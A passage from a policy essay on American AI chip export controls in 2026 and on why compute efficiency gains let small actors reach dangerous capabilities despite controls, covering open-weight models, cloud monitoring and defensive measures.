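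Parekh (*AI*, November 2026) estimated the American lead at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine as Washington and American AI companies restricted chip smuggling, compute rental and training on American models' outputs. The extra compute that Chinese companies rent and what they learn from American models could both explain why the estimated lead is shorter than the ten months in the 10-to-1 example.

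### American export rules in late 2026

The United States loosened its chip export rules in January 2026 and tightened them again in November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had normally refused licences to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. Newer chips such as Blackwell remained off limits in practice.

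Under the new policy, the exporter must show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of its shipments to American users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

Renting was the larger gap. Guidance in May confirmed that companies with Chinese parents need a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide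 a significant amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, across one data centre or several linked ones. The January policy covers chips rated at up to 21,000 units, so about 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s. The rule can therefore affect operations much smaller than the giant clusters of American developers.

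Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and officials will review applications case by case, which leaves some room for approval. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers in those five countries will pass the chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

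The same rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system but never took effect in practice. Some gaps remain, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Suppliers reacted quickly to the November rule. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. It is too early to know how much compute Chinese companies will lose, but the response shows that Washington can restrict chips that it doesn't manufacture and that are already abroad.

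### How high demand can weaken a chokepoint

The more a chip is worth to an excluded buyer, the more that buyer will pay to get around the controls. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 where it is legal, and smuggling it into China adds $15,000 in fees and compensation for the risk of arrest. Smuggling is unprofitable if Chinese buyers will pay only $40,000, but at $60,000 a smuggler earns $15,000 per chip, or $150 million on 10,000 chips. An efficiency gain can raise the price in this way when demand is elastic and supply is limited.

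Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips would account for about 10% of the training compute China gained that year. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At the power use per H100-equivalent implied by Epoch AI's world estimate, that could be as many as 2 million H100-equivalents, several times the total from public allegations a year earlier.

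Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia produce this kind of gap. The trade code also covers ordinary servers, but the servers arriving through those two countries cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Trade data can't show whether each shipment broke the law.

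Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, shows how hard enforcement is. It imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, according to Grunewald. Nvidia audited the company and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the rest, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. American officials still suspect some reached China. Even if none did, the company's legal rentals gave Chinese developers access to more chips than the H200 licences had by then.

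High prices also help rival chipmakers stay profitable when many of their chips are defective. Suppose a processed wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 60 chips. At a 20% yield, 12 chips work and each costs about $833. At 40%, 24 work and each costs about $417. If a finished chip sells for $10,000, production can be profitable at either yield, even after paying for memory and assembly. Low yields still limit how many chips China gets. Controls also give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia.

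Sellers also benefit from looser rules. The decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But high demand doesn't always strengthen the incentive to lobby, because during a shortage Nvidia can sell most of its output elsewhere. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia probably cares more about future sales there, since customers who build their software around Huawei's chips may not come back.

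### The value of a chip and the power to withhold it

The H200 licences show that high demand for compute does not necessarily give Washington leverage. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 in total. Chinese companies needed more compute, yet Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, because Beijing was holding back imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, but did not explain why.

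Chinese companies' demand for the H200 therefore gave Washington little bargaining power over the Chinese government, which was willing to let them go without it. China's leaders may share the reasoning in the Brookings commentary, accepting slower progress now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. They can accept this partly because their companies can still rent or smuggle better chips. If the November rule stops the renting and smuggling, an offer of legal H200s could become more tempting.

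Withholding chips can also slow a rival that makes no concessions. To do this, a government must refuse to sell even when it is offered a lot in return, whereas a government that wants to bargain must be willing to sell. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes much the same choice, between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls. Rhodium thinks a middle path is more likely. That could leave the United States with some of the disadvantages of both, because occasional sales add to China's compute while the threat of another cut-off keeps Chinese companies investing in Huawei.

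## Why the argument fails for small actors

Even if the Jevons argument is right and AI efficiency gains raise the world's total demand for compute, it doesn't follow that control over chips limits what a small actor (a person, group or firm with far less compute than a frontier developer) can do. Total demand rises when banks and hospitals run more AI, but that doesn't increase the number of chips a criminal group needs. The risk from a small actor depends on the least compute needed to reach a given harmful capability, which can fall even as total demand rises.

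### Total compute and minimum compute

Suppose that training a model with some harmful capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, and that the compute needed falls threefold a year, Epoch AI's rough estimate for algorithmic progress. After four years, the same capability takes 1/81 as much compute, or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be 39 times as high by then, but that growth doesn't make the capability any harder to reach.

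We use DeepSeek's V3 to convert these figures into dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, so each chip did about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour. We assume each chip rents for $3 an hour, somewhat above the $2 that DeepSeek used in 2024, because rents rose sharply in early 2026. The last row uses a more recent guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that efficiency improves fourfold a year.

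| | Compute needed | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 FLOP | 8.4 million | $25 million |
| After four years, threefold a year | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 104,000 | $310,000 |
| After four years, fourfold a year | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 33,000 | $100,000 |

If chips also deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year and rental prices fall accordingly, the $310,000 cost drops to about $63,000. All these figures cover only the final training run, and they hold only if the small actor already knows the method.

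The compute needed to train real models to a given capability has fallen in much the same way. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 came out 21 months later and scored higher on Epoch's general capability index with 6.4 times less compute, close to the 6.8 times expected from a threefold annual reduction. Google's small Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, took 49 times less compute than GPT-4 and scored within the margin of error of GPT-4's June 2023 version. At our rates, training it would cost about $1.1 million.

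Gemma's saving is far larger than 15 months of algorithmic progress would explain. Small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, and the figure excludes the training of those larger models. Developers may also tune small models to the tests.

### The access effect

Lennart Heim's defence of chip controls relies on the performance effect. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), derives both this effect and its counterpart, the access effect, from one simple model. The access effect means that better methods let more actors reach an existing capability.

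A developer spends i dollars on training. One function, f_h, converts the dollars into operations, and another, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys more performance (the performance effect) and the same performance costs less (the access effect). For example, training a program to recognise the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

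Pilz and colleagues include cheaper chips in "compute efficiency", whereas we treat them separately from efficiency gains. The distinction hardly matters for a small actor, because cheaper chips and efficiency gains both reduce its compute bill.

The paper then describes three kinds of actor: large developers, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developers become able to, then the companies, and finally the individuals and small groups.

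We can add numbers to this. If a capability takes M operations, an actor can afford b, and needs fall threefold a year, the wait in years is

t = ln(M/b) / ln 3

If a capability requires 10^26 FLOP today, a developer with 3 × 10^25 waits about a year for efficiency gains to bring it within reach, a company with 10^24 waits 4.2 years, and a small group with 10^22 waits 8.4 years. Having ten times less compute adds only 2.1 years. If the large developer buys more chips, it extends its lead over the small group, but the small group still reaches the capability on the same date.

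Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, because most such capabilities are likely to appear in big general-purpose models. A recent event fits this conclusion. On 1 December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

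The rule has exceptions. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological models could be dangerous without much compute. AlphaFold, a biological model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3 in the same year. A large developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until many people are using it.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further gains hardly mattered and everyone else could catch up. The same may be true of some harmful capabilities, in which case a small actor could do the harm without matching the leaders.

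Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to watch the largest developers most closely. Governments could require those developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results, so that society can prepare before the capabilities spread. The advice is sound as long as there is enough time between discovery and spread. But the paper's curves are only illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate that time. In our example, the small group reaches the same capability about seven years after the large developer, but only if it has to train the model itself.

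### Downloading a model instead of training one

When a developer releases an open-weight model, a small actor can skip the training and pay only to run it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations, so a token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, excluding some extra work on long texts. Running a billion tokens through V3 therefore takes about 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/45,000 of the compute DeepSeek used to train it.

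A distilled model is also cheaper to run because it is smaller. According to Epoch AI's data, a distilled version with about 33 billion parameters was available two days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It was small enough to run on one high-end gaming card and scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini, which had come out four months earlier. Small actors who used it did not have to pay for training the large model or distilling it.

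Someone still needs the compute to train a model before others can download it. A small actor who relies on downloads has to wait until a large developer reaches a capability and chooses to release a model that has it. Export controls on states could therefore delay small actors indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models. That delay ends when the model is released. Pilz and colleagues note that the developer can then neither recall the model nor set rules for its use.

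### The delay before frontier capability reaches one machine

Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match frontier performance. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters stored in compressed form. Epoch compared the trend in the best scores among models of that size with the trend at the frontier, using data up to August 2025. The small models were behind by 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on a test of general knowledge, 6.3 on a combined index and 12.4 in a ranking based on users' preferences.

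The real delay is probably longer. Epoch AI says developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The calculation also assumes about 8,000 tokens of text, while a reasoning model can easily write 20,000. The working record of that much text takes up more memory, which by Epoch's figures would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. Agents that work for hours would be even harder to run on one card.

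Open-weight models of any size have been closer to the frontier. From January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. This estimate treats an open model as caught up once the closed one is no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. By 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

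Average scores can understate the gap in dangerous skills. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the open-weight Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. So a model can score less than half as high as the leaders on a test and still be only about half a year behind.

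| Source | What is behind the frontier | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to August 2025 | Best open model on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model of any size | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model of any size | About 3 months |

The newest open-weight models don't fit on one graphics card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even compressed, they take up about 1,500 gigabytes, the memory of nearly 50 RTX 5090s. A user could instead rent about 20 H100 chips for roughly $60 an hour at our assumed price. That cost might put off a hobbyist, but it wouldn't stop an organised criminal group.

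Forecasts for single machines are slower than Epoch AI's past trend. Osman (2026, *The Desktop Frontier*) expects one RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. In a September blog post, jyn (2026, *tokens too cheap to meter*) expects ordinary hardware to reach the quality of today's frontier in three to six years. These are personal judgements, but they may be more accurate than the trend for agents, which need more memory than a model taking a short exam. The difference between one year and five matters a great deal to a government planning its defences. On any of these estimates, though, the capability arrives much sooner than in our example of a small group that trains its own model.

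### Attackers with cheap open models

Criminals are already using these models. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an NCSC post from 24 November 2026, described a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as reported in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers who use open models or API resellers need no training compute.

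The agency also found that the software let attackers work faster, at greater scale and for longer, but gave them no new capability. Its activity was easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The account is therefore strong evidence that small actors can use AI for ordinary crime without advanced chips of their own, but it isn't evidence that they can use it to cause a catastrophe.

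Open models are also getting better at long tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made closed models commercially successful. These skills are useful to attackers as well as to honest programmers.

### Harm that needs many copies

Defenders of chip controls can reply that large-scale harm needs large-scale inference. This is true of mass surveillance, for example, which a group with one gaming card can't carry out.

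Even so, large operations need less compute as inference gets more efficient, so they eventually come within reach of small actors too, though later than small operations do. Suppose an operation needs 10,000 chips for a month, which costs about $22 million at $3 per chip-hour. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same work 3.2-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for one benchmark, the operation would cost about $2 million after two years.

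The argument fails when the harm doesn't depend on how much AI the attacker runs. A single hack of a hospital network can be very damaging, and a disease, once released, spreads without further use of AI. The most worrying uses of AI by small actors are of this kind, because the attacker needs to use a good enough model only once or a few times.

### Defenders with more compute

Large developers and governments have better models than a small actor and can run many more copies of them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using these models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the best models stop improving, defenders could still run more copies than a small actor.

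This is already happening in software. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was allowing people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If open models are six or seven months behind the best closed models on cyber skills, defenders with the closed models have about that long to fix the flaws they find.

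A fix protects only those who install it. If 99% of 10,000 organisations update their systems in time, an attacker can still attack the other 100. More compute for defenders as a whole does little for a small clinic with no security staff.

Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks the system it is attacking, but a defensive agent that shuts down a hospital's network by mistake causes the harm it was meant to prevent. The NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

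In biology, an advantage in compute may help defenders even less. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. A cure would also need to be tested and manufactured, which takes time however many chips the defenders have.

### Monitoring rented chips

Most small actors own few chips, so they would have to rent them for a large training run. A few cloud companies own much of the world's AI compute. Pilz and colleagues propose that these companies check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm.

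Cloud monitoring works best for large training runs. In our example, training the harmful model today takes 8.4 million chip-hours, or about 11,700 chips for 30 days. Few customers rent that many, and a cloud company could reasonably ask what they are for. If efficiency triples every year, the same model will take about 145 chips for 30 days after four years. If it quadruples every year, the model will take about 46. Even a rule that started at 570 chips, roughly the threshold in the November export rule on remote access, would miss both runs.

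Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but they would then have to check more and more universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses. An attacker could still divide the work between several providers or use one in a country with weaker rules, and running a downloaded model at home involves no cloud company. Monitoring can therefore give early warning of the most advanced training runs, as Pilz and colleagues intend, but it is a poor way to stop people from using capabilities that already exist.

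### Scarce chips and high rents

The last reply follows from the Jevons argument itself: if efficiency raises demand while supply is tight, chip rents go up and small actors may be priced out. The 2026 shortage has made large training runs harder to afford for anyone without a large budget, which is why CNAS worried about academic researchers.

However, if the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls to a third each year, rents would have to triple every year to keep the cost of training to that level from falling. H100 rents rose 40% in early 2026. If they rose that much over a full year, the cost would still fall by more than half.

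In the earlier model with a fixed supply of chips, a Jevons effect doesn't make a fixed task more expensive either. Even with an elasticity of 3, far above the value near 1 that best fits the evidence, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise the price of a chip-hour 4.6-fold, and the task would still cost 54% less. The task could become more expensive only if demand from other causes grew faster than efficiency.

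High rental prices for compute also don't affect someone who already owns a gaming card. So scarcity keeps small actors from reaching the frontier, but it only briefly delays their access to capabilities that were at the frontier a few years ago.

### Controls on other things than chips

Chip controls are weak against small actors, so Pilz and colleagues also recommend measures that don't depend on chips. One is to avoid publishing the parameters of the most capable models and give only responsible researchers access. This would lengthen the time between a capability's discovery and its spread, but nearly every leading developer would have to agree, because a small actor could download a dangerous capability from any developer that released it. Withholding the parameters also makes it harder for independent researchers to examine the models.

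Pilz and colleagues advise governments to prepare such limits early for capabilities that strongly favour attackers, because a government can't undo a release. They also discuss a joint pause in development, which would work only while few developers have the capability. Efficiency would keep improving during a long pause, so more actors would become able to break it.

Governments can also control the physical things that some harms require. Companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders, and governments can restrict certain laboratory equipment. These checks would still work if everyone had a capable model at home, because the model can't supply the materials. They don't protect against attacks that need only a computer. The most useful measures against those attacks are the ordinary security practices that the NCSC recommends.
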